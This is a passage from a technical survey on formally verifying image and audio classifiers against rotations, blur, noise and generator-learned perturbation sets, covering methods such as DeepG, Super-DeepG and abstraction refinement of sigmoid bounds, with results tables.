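To colour a pixel in a rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position back by the angle and looks up that point in the original. The point usually falls between four pixel centres, so the program averages their values, giving closer pixels more weight. This is called bilinear interpolation. The point's position depends on the sine and cosine of the angle, and the weights are products of horizontal and vertical distances, so each pixel's value is a curved function of the angle, with kinks where the four neighbours change.

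Mohapatra and colleagues also wrote these operations as a layer, but the linear bounds were very loose. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, one pass certified an average of only 0.008 degrees of rotation. The certified range is small partly because a successful pass also certifies every blend of the images it covers. If a single stroke turns by 45 degrees either way, the blends include an X, which may belong to another class. The range of angles therefore has to be split, and they found that good results would take about 40,000 pieces. They reduced the computation by calculating each unit's limits on small pieces and then sharing one set of linear bounds among many pieces. This raised the certified average to 10.65 degrees, but the smallest rotation they found that caused an error averaged 30.81 degrees.

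Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), avoided bounding sine, cosine and interpolation separately, because each bound adds slack. Their system, DeepG, encloses the whole transformation between two straight lines for each pixel. It finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Sample some angles, compute the pixel's value at each, and fit the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
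2. Bound how far this line could rise above the true curve between the samples. This step uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast a function can change. If the line exceeds the curve by d in the middle of an interval of width w, it exceeds it by at most d + Lw/2 anywhere in the interval. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest limit until the result is within a chosen tolerance.
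3. Lower the line by that limit, so that it is below the curve everywhere.

They work through one pixel of an MNIST digit for angles φ from 0 to π/4. Five samples between 0.1 and 0.7 give values falling from 0.98 to 0.44, and the fitted line is 1.07 − 0.9φ. This line is wrong near φ = 0, where it exceeds 1, the highest value a pixel can have. The second step limits the excess to 0.1 (0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02) and lowers the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.9φ. The verifier receives two such lines for every pixel, all functions of the same φ, so the pixels remain linked.

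For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST images that the network classified correctly, compared with 7.1% for interval limits on each pixel. For translations of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77.0% and 0%. The 77.0% came from a network trained on both shifted images and adversarial pixel noise. For an ordinarily trained network, the figure was only 12.0%, and standard accuracy was also slightly lower (98.7% compared with 99.1%). Training on noise probably helped because a verifier handles the gap between the two lines as if it were noise.

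DeepG is slow, however. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present a faster version, Super-DeepG, which they developed to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. It gives the same kind of bounds without the iterative steps. The researchers prove that the best line in the first step always touches at least one sample, so the tool can try each sample in turn and calculate the best slope directly, with no optimisation solver. For the correction, it divides the range into a fixed grid instead of repeatedly splitting the worst interval. A graphics processor can do both steps for all pixels at once.

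The table shows results for rotations of up to 30 degrees on 100 MNIST images. The network classifies 98 of these images correctly when they are not rotated. The table includes the method from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), which uses several lines on each side of each pixel's curve to enclose it more closely.

| Method | Width of each piece | Images certified | Seconds per image |
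|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Piecewise linear | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.1 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.4 |

Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, and the piecewise figures come from that method's own publication. Still, the speed makes narrow pieces practical, and with one-degree pieces every correctly classified image has a certificate. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65 of 100 images, out of a possible 74. DeepG took 40 minutes per image, and Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds with its faster settings. FGV, a very fast interval-based tool, stopped improving at 23 images on the same network, though it does well on networks trained for it.

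Larger images remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training. Super-DeepG also handles only classification so far, so it can't yet verify a network that outputs a position, as finding a runway requires. Randomized smoothing can cover rotations too, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

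### Blur, camera shake and sound

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The table of weights is called a kernel, and applying it across the image is a convolution. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) makes the weights depend on a strength z, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full blur). For diagonal camera shake over three pixels, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the two diagonal neighbours each have weight z/3. The weights always sum to 1, so overall brightness stays the same.

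Convolution is linear, so the altered image is x + z(x̃ − x), where x is the original image, x̃ is the fully blurred image and z is the strength. An ordinary image library can compute x̃, and the extra layer needs only one input. Brückner and Lomuscio applied this to 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters. In every case, the verifier either proved the network robust or found a counterexample. With a three-by-three box blur, which averages all nine pixels, it proved robustness for 46 images at strengths up to 0.2 and for 32 at strengths up to 1. With a nine-by-nine box blur at strengths up to 1, it proved robustness for only 10. Sharpening with a nine-by-nine kernel did much less harm, and 40 images passed.

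They compared this with an earlier method that lets each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood. That method proved nothing on any of their networks, even with the smallest kernel, because its boxes again let every pixel change independently of the others.

At z = 0.5, the linear formula produces an equal mix of the sharp image and the fully blurred one, but a camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter blur. A proof for a nine-pixel shake therefore doesn't cover a five-pixel shake.

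*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* extends the method to sound and heart recordings with a tool called VeriS. Echoes and filters that remove high or low frequencies are convolutions, so they need only the one linear layer. Time-warping, which stretches some parts of a recording and compresses others, needs interpolation, much as rotation does, so VeriS calculates a weight for every pair of old and new positions. A voice recording with 4,000 samples has 16 million pairs. With three ReLUs per pair, the extra layers have 48 million units, over a thousand times as many as the classifier itself has.

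The evaluation had 5,508 problems on networks for voice commands, heart rhythms and images, with time limits of 30 or 60 seconds. The tool settled 78% of them, but this figure includes counterexamples. It proved 3,529 problems (64%) and refuted 760 (14%). The two kinds of transformation gave very different results:

| Transformation | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
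| Filters, echo and motion blur | 3,564 | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |
| Time-warping | 1,944 | 947 | 0 | 997 |

The results depended heavily on how the problems were encoded and split. The first version of the time-warping layers used absolute values, and the verifiers solved none of the 1,944 problems. Replacing each absolute value |x| with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and merging adjacent linear steps made 947 provable. On the sound and heart filters, α,β-CROWN settled at least 90% of problems when it split the range of z, but at most 39% when it split on unstable units. When the filters and blurs were converted to pixel-style limits, the verifiers proved none of the 3,564 problems.

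### Distortion and noise together

A vibrating camera produces blur, and its sensor adds noise to each pixel independently. A proof for blur alone covers only blurred images without noise. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines blur and noise. It uses a layer with a variable for each kernel weight and an independent noise variable for each pixel, so a five-by-five kernel on an MNIST image has 25 + 784 = 809 inputs instead of one.

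They ran 14,340 verification problems on five sets of image networks. For horizontal motion blur, α,β-CROWN gave these results on 300 problems, with noise of up to 0.04 per pixel:

| Perturbation set | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur, variable strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Independent kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Independent weights, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
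| Independent weights, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

We should expect more failures from a larger set, so it matters whether the added images are realistic. In a separate comparison, Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples that still looked similar to the original. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, independent noise alone produced such counterexamples in none of the problems, while the combined set produced them in 99%. On a group of CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, the share rose from 5% to 24%.

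Letting the kernel weights vary independently adds some unrealistic changes. In the example for blur at angles between 0 and 45 degrees, eleven weights vary separately between 0 and 0.2, so their sum can range from 0 to 2.2, whereas a true motion blur keeps it at 1. Some of the counterexamples may therefore come from large changes in brightness instead of blur. A more realistic test would keep the fixed blur with its single strength and add only the noise.

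### Knowing the formula and its range

All of these proofs depend on having the right formula. Paterson and colleagues assume uniform haze, but real haze fades distant objects more than near ones. They acknowledge that realistic haze needs a more complex model. Similarly, the rotation proofs cover images that a program has rotated by interpolation, while a tilted camera records the scene directly. A network could pass such a proof and still fail on the real image.

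Sometimes a device's manufacturer can supply the formula. *veriFIRE* (2026) verifies a wildfire detector using the manufacturer's model of the sensor's blur. The model has four parameters: two offsets, the intensity of the target, and a blur width that depends on manufacturing. Verifiers could not handle the model's operations directly, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it and put that network in front of the detector. They judge the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise, but the proof covers only the imitation. Extending it to the original formula would require a bound on the error.

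The parameter range also has to match the conditions in use. A proof for rotations of up to 10 degrees gives no guarantee at 11, so an engineer needs to know how far the camera can turn in its mount. Too wide a range can also mislead. At full density, the haze formula turns every sign into a solid block of colour, and both convolutional networks that Paterson and colleagues tested classified this block as a 50 km/h sign. Signs for 50 km/h therefore appeared almost immune to haze, even though they were unreadable at full density.

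Real conditions often combine several changes, and each one adds a parameter. Balunović and colleagues certified only 34.0% of correctly classified MNIST images when they combined small changes in scale, rotation, contrast and brightness, even though random tests found no errors. The low figure therefore seems to be due more to loose bounds than to fragile networks. When no usable formula exists, researchers use learned generators.

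## Perturbation sets learned from data

No usable formula describes how snow changes an image of a road sign. Snow covers parts of the sign, dims the light and fades the colours, and the result depends on the scene. But a camera can record the same sign in clear weather and in snow, and a generator can learn from many such pairs to turn a clean image into a snowy one. The generator uses a short code for details such as the amount of snow. Researchers call the space of these codes the latent space.

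### From pairs of images to a set

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, build the generator with a conditional variational autoencoder. This method trains three networks together on pairs of a clean image x and an altered image x̃:

1. The encoder takes both images and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code. These numbers define a normal distribution over codes that describe the change from x to x̃.
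2. The decoder takes the clean image and a code drawn from this distribution, and outputs an image. Training reduces the squared difference between this image and x̃.
3. The prior network takes only the clean image and outputs its own mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate. Training also reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior's.

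The prior is necessary because a new image comes without an altered version, so the encoder cannot process it. After training, the decoder serves as the generator G, and the learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here δ is a radius in the latent space, ‖z‖ is the Euclidean norm, and zσ(x) multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate.

Because μ and σ depend on x, each image has its own region of codes. Suppose the code is a single number for fog thickness, and δ is 2. For a photograph of a long road, the prior might give μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, so the codes run from 0 to 2. For a close-up of a sign, it might give μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, so they run from 0.2 to 0.6. With more coordinates, the region is an ellipsoid whose axes have different lengths for different images. The same δ can therefore allow very different amounts of change, and Wu and colleagues note that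 certified radii are relative to both the image and the generator.

A learned set may not contain the clean image, which a norm ball always does. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark of sheared MNIST digits in which the ball of codes is centred on the average change for each digit. Wu and colleagues trained their own shear generator on strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, so its target was never an unsheared digit. A small ball around the centre probably covers moderately sheared digits and leaves out the clean digit and the most strongly sheared ones.

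Wong and Kolter choose the radius δ from held-out validation pairs. For each pair, they measure the distance from μ(x) to the encoder's mean, in units of σ(x), and set δ to the largest distance. One unusual pair can therefore enlarge the set for every image. They accept this because a set that is too small would understate what an attacker could do.

### Two tests of fit

A norm ball is correct by definition, but a learned set is only an estimate of the real shift. Wong and Kolter propose two properties that it should have:

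- **Necessary subset:** the set contains an image close to each real altered image. For a pair (x, x̃), the approximation error is the smallest distance between x̃ and any image in S(x).
- **Sufficient likelihood:** real alterations are probable under the model. If codes come from the prior's normal distribution, cut off at radius δ, the average probability density that the model gives to x̃ should be high.

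They estimate the approximation error with a gradient search over the codes. The search may miss the best code, so it can overstate the error but not understate it. For likelihood, they draw random codes and average the squared difference between the resulting images and x̃.

Neither test rules out a set that is too large. The set of all possible images would have zero approximation error, but no classifier could be robust on it. Wong and Kolter also report how far the set extends from each altered image, but they do not treat a large distance as a fault. A set of rotated digits has to contain images that differ greatly from one another.

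### What the theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter prove that successful training leads to both properties. They assume that, for a given pair, training has reached two thresholds. The squared error of the decoder's image, summed over pixels and averaged over the encoder's codes, is at most E. The KL divergence in coordinate i of the code is at most Kᵢ/2. (They state the first threshold as a lower bound R on the average log-likelihood, which gives E = −2R − m log 2π for m pixel values.)

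Let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the code. Theorem 1 says that some z satisfies both

‖z‖ ≤ Br + √(ΣKᵢ) and ‖G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) − x̃‖² ≤ E/(1 − α),

where B depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach zero. The proof has two steps. If every code in the encoder's own ball of radius r had an error above E/(1 − α), the average would exceed E, so at least one code must do better. The KL limits then bound how far that code can lie from the prior's centre.

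For example, if a code has eight coordinates, the share is 90% and Kᵢ = 0.1 for each coordinate, then r is 3.66 and B is 1.23. The theorem guarantees a code within a radius of 5.4 whose squared error is at most 1.11E.

Theorem 2 bounds the average squared error over the set. If codes are drawn from the prior's normal distribution, cut off at radius r, this error is at most HE/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ. In the example, H exceeds 10²⁰, so the bound has no practical value. The total KL divergence in the example is at most 0.4, whereas the three trained models discussed below had values from 22 to 69. The theorems explain why this kind of training should produce a good set, but checking whether it did requires measurements.

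The guarantees also leave several gaps:

- **Individual inputs.** Training reduces the average loss over many pairs, so the thresholds may fail for a particular image. Checking them requires the altered version of that image, and anyone who has it can measure the approximation error directly.
- **Missing shifts.** Both theorems are about pairs that meet the assumption. They give no guarantee for a kind of snow that the training pairs did not include.
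- **The worst image in the set.** An error can be tiny on average and huge at a few codes. Wong and Kolter give the example of a narrow spike. With a height of 100, its average under a normal distribution is still below 0.01. A verifier has to cover every code, including those in the spike.
- **Small radii.** Wu and colleagues used codes with eight coordinates and tested a range of shifts at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Even if the encoder and prior agree perfectly, a ball of radius 0.5 holds less than one part in 100,000 of the normal distribution, and the error bound in Theorem 1 rises to more than 100,000 times E. Such a ball may still contain many real altered images, but the theorem does not show that it does.

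### How well the sets fit

Wong and Kolter measured the fit on three data sets. For MNIST, a program rotated each digit by up to 45 degrees in either direction, scaled it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and placed it at random on a larger canvas. Training with one altered version of each digit gave about the same approximation error as training with an unlimited number.

For CIFAR-10, they used a public collection of digitally corrupted images, taking twelve corruptions at their highest severity. These were snow, frost, fog, four kinds of blur, and changes to brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and compression. Pairing each image with its twelve corrupted versions gave 600,000 pairs for training and validation and 120,000 for testing.

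The lighting data were photographs of about a thousand indoor scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. None of the conditions is the unaltered original, so Wong and Kolter paired photographs of the same scene at random. They tested the learned perturbation set on 30 scenes held out of training.

The table gives the mean squared difference per pixel between a real altered image and images in the learned set, averaged over the test data.

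| Shift | Latent radius | Closest image found | Random images | Farthest image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST transformations | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Indoor lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

In each row, the closest image in the set is several times nearer to the real one than a random image is. But the rows cannot be compared with each other. A mean squared difference above 1 is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1, so the MNIST pixels must have been on a wider scale. The MNIST value of 0.11 therefore does not mean that set fits about twenty times worse than the others.

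Even a small error matters for a proof. If the CIFAR-10 pixels run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per colour value, which is nine times the 2/255 that norm-ball certificates for CIFAR-10 often cover. The real corrupted image is therefore near the set but usually not in it, so a proof for the set does not strictly apply to that image. To include it, a verifier would also have to cover a ball around every generated image, which would bring back many of the independent pixel changes that the generator was supposed to exclude.

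The latent radius also depends on the type of corruption, so it is not a simple scale of severity. In the CIFAR-10 set, a ball of radius 5 contains the codes of more than half of the altered images, including all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but none of the snow, frost or fog. A certificate at that radius could therefore cover most of the test corruptions without covering any of these weather effects. Wong and Kolter trained classifiers on these sets and certified some of the classifiers statistically, so the corruptions their results cover depend on the chosen radius.

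### Learning without pairs

Pairs are hard to collect because someone has to photograph the same scene in both conditions. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) instead uses two separate collections, such as traffic signs in clear weather and other traffic signs in snow. It mainly uses MUNIT, an image-translation method that splits each image into its content and its conditions, then keeps the content and varies the conditions. A second network learns to distinguish the generated images from real snowy ones, while MUNIT is trained to make them indistinguishable.

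This aim concerns whole collections, so it does not ensure that each image changes correctly. If a collection contains equal numbers of 3s and 5s, a generator could match the snowy collection perfectly by turning every 3 into a snowy 5 and every 5 into a snowy 3. MUNIT separates out the content to prevent such swaps. Without pairs, however, there is no x̃ for measuring the approximation error. The region of codes is also less closely tied to the data. Robey and colleagues let each coordinate run from −1 to 1 for every image, a choice they say is not fundamental.

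Their method seems to learn something general about a shift. In one experiment, they trained a snow generator on signs with no snow and with mild snow, then used it to train a classifier. The classifier was right 70.7% of the time in the heaviest snow, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training that included labelled images of mild snow. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, also found that training with learned snow and rain models was more accurate than standard alternatives. A proof would require images of heavy snow to lie inside the learned set. Neither result shows that they do, because a classifier can benefit from training on rough imitations.

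Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, now produce more realistic images than most autoencoders, but recent robustness research has mainly used them for purposes other than defining perturbation sets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them to supply training images and internal features for classifiers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses one to remove noise before classification, and its certificates cover ordinary Euclidean balls. A diffusion model could define a perturbation set as a decoder does, but an exact proof would have to follow the bounds through every denoising step. Statistical methods avoid this because they only need samples. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies a statistical method to the latent space of an image generator.

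### When the generator is wrong

The main objection to learned sets is that the value of a proof depends on how accurately the generator models the real shift. The generator may produce images that the real shift never would, such as a digit too distorted to read. The classifier then fails the specification because of inputs that would not occur in use. The generator may also miss part of the real shift, in which case the proof is valid but covers less than its users believe.

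Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that a failed verification produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect. The classifier is at fault if the image shows a readable digit with a plausible shear, but if it shows nonsense, the generator is at fault and may need more training data in that region. They add that a successful proof still shows that the classifier is robust on a large class of inputs.

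Inspecting counterexamples works well for a generator that produces more than the intended perturbations, but a successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect. If training fails so badly that the generator returns the clean image for every latent code, the perturbation set contains only that image, and every correctly classified input is certified at any radius. A generator that learned light snow but not heavy snow would also make the classifier look more robust, but the failure would be harder to notice.

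Robey and colleagues tested how the quality of a learned generator affects robustness. They saved versions of a contrast generator at different points between 10 and 4,000 training steps, then trained classifiers with each version. The classifiers became more robust as the generator improved. The version from step 10 produced only noise, and training with it gave almost no benefit. In a verification problem, such noise would probably lead to obvious counterexamples. Robey and colleagues also warn that even a well-trained generator is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

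Verifying the generator itself can catch some errors. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator produces an image of the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every code in a small range. If the second network's estimates are accurate, such a proof can show that the generator places the vehicle at about the right distance, but not that the images include the conditions on a real road.

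Finding what a generator has missed requires altered images from outside its training data. Wong and Kolter's approximation error can measure this if the search uses the radius in the certificate, not the larger radius of the full set. The error should also be reported separately for each kind of shift, because a low average can hide a failure to reproduce snow. Wu and colleagues created their shifts with software, so they could produce as many new test pairs as they wanted, but testing on real snow requires taking more photographs.

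## Proving robustness over a learned perturbation set

A learned perturbation set usually has a complicated shape in image space, but the codes that produce it fill a small ball. Wu and colleagues therefore verify robustness over the codes instead of the images, which turns the task into an ordinary norm-ball problem.

### Joining the generator to the classifier

The construction works like the brightness layer, with a trained generator G in place of the formula. For a clean image x and a classifier f:

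1. Run the prior network on x to get the mean μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x). Because x does not change during the proof, both are now lists of constants.
2. Add a linear layer that turns z into the code μ(x) + zσ(x).
3. Pass this code and the clean image to the generator, then pass the generated image to the classifier.

Together these steps form one network, f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))), which maps z to class scores. The classifier is correct on the whole learned set exactly when this network predicts the correct class for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, which is a norm-ball specification centred on z = 0.

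In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the ball has eight dimensions, far fewer than a ball of pixel changes. Their algorithm needs linear constraints on the input, so it can handle the box |zᵢ| ≤ δ but not a Euclidean ball. The box contains the ball of the same radius, so a proof over the box also holds for the ball.

The verifier has a smaller input but a longer network to analyze, because the network includes the generator as well as the classifier. In the smallest MNIST experiment, the classifier has 64 hidden units, while the generator has 200 hidden units and 784 output units, so the generator contributes 984 of the 1,048 nonlinear units that the verifier must bound.

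### Why the generator's last layer is hard to verify

Most image generators end in sigmoid units or similar S-shaped ones. The sigmoid function,

ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ),

turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which suits a pixel. There is one such unit for every pixel value, so an MNIST generator has 784 and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072.

Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid is curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits makes it exactly linear. Before Wu and colleagues' work, verifiers that accepted sigmoids enclosed each one between fixed bounds that they could not tighten if the proof failed. Splitting the ReLUs could still help, but the slack from hundreds of sigmoids remained. Earlier proofs that included a generator avoided the problem by assuming the generator was piecewise linear, which rules out most image generators.

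Enclosing every sigmoid in many short lines from the start would tighten the bounds, but each bend in a bound may add a case for the verifier to check, and the cases multiply across thousands of units. Most of that detail is also unnecessary, because the proof usually depends on only some of the pixels.

### Refining the bounds where a proof fails

Wu and colleagues add detail only after a failed proof indicates where to put it. Their algorithm adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in formal verification:

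1. **Start with coarse bounds.** Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, computed as in CROWN. Keep the ReLUs and the linear layers exact.
2. **Attempt a proof.** Give the simplified problem to the verifier Marabou. If it finds no counterexample, the specification holds and the algorithm stops.
3. **Check the counterexample.** Otherwise, Marabou returns a value for every unit in the network. For each sigmoid, compare the returned output q with ρ(p), where p is the returned input. If they agree for every sigmoid, the counterexample is real and the specification is false.
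4. **Refine.** If they disagree somewhere, the counterexample is spurious. For some or all of the sigmoids that disagree, add a bound with two straight pieces that rules out the returned pair (p, q).
5. **Repeat from step 2** with the tighter problem.

For example, suppose a sigmoid's input v ranges from 0 to 4. The curve rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and the coarse lower bound is the straight line between these endpoints. Marabou returns a counterexample with v = 2, a pixel value of 0.75 and a margin of −0.3. This pixel value satisfies the bound because it is above the line's height of 0.741 at v = 2, but the true value is ρ(2) = 0.881. If the pixel has a weight of 5 in the margin and all the other values are right, correcting it raises the margin by 5 × 0.131 to about 0.35, so the counterexample was a false alarm.

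The new bound is

- 0.5 + 0.190v for v up to 2
- 0.881 + 0.051(v − 2) for v above 2.

It touches the curve at v = 2, so the pair (2, 0.75) is no longer allowed. It also tightens the bound at other inputs:

| Input v | True pixel value | Old lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.621 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.741 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
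| 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

The bound needs a bend because the curve flattens as v rises. Any single straight line through the point (2, 0.881) would rise above the curve on at least one side and rule out true pixel values. For negative inputs the curve steepens as v rises, so the tangent at p is a valid lower bound without a bend. False points above the curve need the mirror image of these rules.

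When the range includes both negative and positive inputs, the rules can give a loose bound. Suppose v ranges from −4 to 4 and the false point lies below the curve at v = −2. To the right of −2, Wu and colleagues choose a slope no greater than the curve's minimum slope there, which is 0.018. A line with a slope of 0.105 would also stay below the curve and give a much tighter bound. They note that a search could find better slopes, but they prefer formulas that are quick to compute.

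Correcting every sigmoid at once could overload the verifier, and one new bound is enough to exclude the current counterexample. The algorithm therefore adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles this limit each round.

The loop is sound because every version of the simplified problem includes everything the real network can do. The first lines enclose each sigmoid, and each new bound stays on the correct side of the whole curve. Refinement therefore removes only values that the real network cannot produce. If the simplified problem has no counterexample, neither does the real network. A reported counterexample is equally reliable, apart from rounding, because all of its values match the network's.

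A sound method may still never return an answer. Each round removes the latest false counterexample, but approximating a curve can introduce new ones indefinitely, ever closer to the true values. In practice, a time limit ends the search.

### How much the refinement adds

Wu and colleagues measured the largest latent radius they could certify, starting at zero and increasing it in steps of 0.02 until a step failed, with a limit of 20 minutes per step. They compared three methods on the first 100 correctly classified test images: linear bounds alone, branch and bound on the ReLUs with the sigmoid bounds left unchanged, and the refinement loop. The table gives the mean radius for four of their ten combinations of generator and classifier.

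| Shift and networks | Linear bounds | Branch and bound | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear, smallest generator and classifier | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| MNIST shear, largest generator and classifier | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, simpler generator and classifier | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, more complex generator and classifier | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

Refinement gave the largest mean radius in all ten combinations, but most of the improvement came from branching. Branch and bound raised the mean radius by 25% to 41% over linear bounds, and refinement raised it by a further 5% to 13%. The gain from refinement was between 0.006 and 0.018, less than one step of the search. Refinement also took longer, with the average time at the largest certified radius rising from 8 seconds to 84 for the first pair in the table.

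Because latent radii depend on the generator, the smaller radii in the second row do not show that the larger classifier is less robust.

A separate test supports refining the sigmoid bounds only where needed. When Wu and colleagues gave all 784 sigmoids two-piece upper and lower bounds from the start, the mean radius for the first MNIST pair was 0.137, slightly worse than keeping the original linear bounds and branching on the ReLUs. Three pieces per bound gave the same radius and took longer.

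The loop also works for pixel norm balls when the classifier contains sigmoids. Wu and colleagues applied it to four sigmoid networks, starting from PRIMA, a method that bounds groups of units together and is usually tighter than CROWN. PRIMA alone proved 230 specifications, and refinement raised the total to 299. The largest gain was on a nine-layer network, where the number rose from 57 to 96 and the average time per proof rose from 136 seconds to 324. On 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved 29, and refinement added only one more.

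### Results for different shifts

Wu and colleagues then ran the full method on ten shifts, using one classifier for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, both with only ordinary training. For each shift, the table gives how many were certified out of 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly when unaltered.

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
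| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

On MNIST, changes that move the strokes of a digit were much harder to certify at larger radii than changes in brightness, contrast or sharpness. For shear, doubling the radius reduced the number of proofs from 76 to 4. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where the same generator and classifier had a mean certified radius of 0.122.

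Wu and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such results to find the shifts to which a network is most vulnerable, and then retrain it. To rank the shifts, the developer would first have to convert each radius into degrees, brightness or another physical unit, because each row has its own generator. The rotation generator was trained on digits turned by up to 60 degrees either way, and the brightness generator on increases of up to 0.5.

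An image without a certificate may still be robust. The table counts only proofs, so the remaining images include both those with real counterexamples and those for which the verifier reached the 20-minute limit on each attempt. For shear at a radius of 0.5, there were no proofs, but the average running time was only 136 seconds, which suggests that many of these attempts ended quickly with a counterexample.

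The networks were also small. The MNIST classifier had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not handle popular architectures such as ResNet.

### Lines through the latent space

A smaller set of codes makes the proof easier. In *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) verify the line segment between the codes of two images, such as two poses of the same object. The decoder turns this segment into a gradual change from one image to the other, and the classifier must give the same answer throughout.

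A line has a useful property when both networks are piecewise linear. As the code moves along it, the class scores follow a chain of straight pieces, so their lowest values occur at the ends of the pieces. In the two-unit example, let the input move from (2, 1) to (1, 2) as t goes from 0 to 1. The sum of the inputs stays at 3 and their difference is 1 − 2t, so

s = 2.5 − ReLU(1 − 2t).

The score s rises from 1.5 at t = 0 to 2.5 at t = 0.5 and then stays there. Checking t = 0, 0.5 and 1 proves that s is positive at every point on the line, with no approximation.

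Large networks can divide a line segment into very many pieces. Hanspal and Lomuscio report in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* that Mirman and colleagues' exact guarantees did not scale beyond small networks. On a network with 64,000 units, the exact guarantees succeeded for 23.8% of the segments. To go further, Mirman and colleagues replaced some pieces with boxes and made guarantees only about the probability that a random point on the segment produces a correctly classified image. Such a guarantee can hold even when a short stretch of the segment produces errors.

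*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCERT, which certifies robustness to changes along single directions in the latent space. Each direction corresponds to one recognisable change, such as a weather effect or the opening of a person's eyes, so the certificate has a clear meaning. However, it doesn't cover combinations of changes, as a certificate over a ball of latent codes would.

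### Aircraft taxiing

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two latent values that account for other changes in the scene. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network that turns these numbers into a steering command, and Katz, Corso and colleagues used this combined network to prove safety properties.

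For this network, unlike the classifiers above, the generator produces the whole view instead of altering a given photograph. A proof can therefore cover a range of positions and headings, not just variations of one test image.

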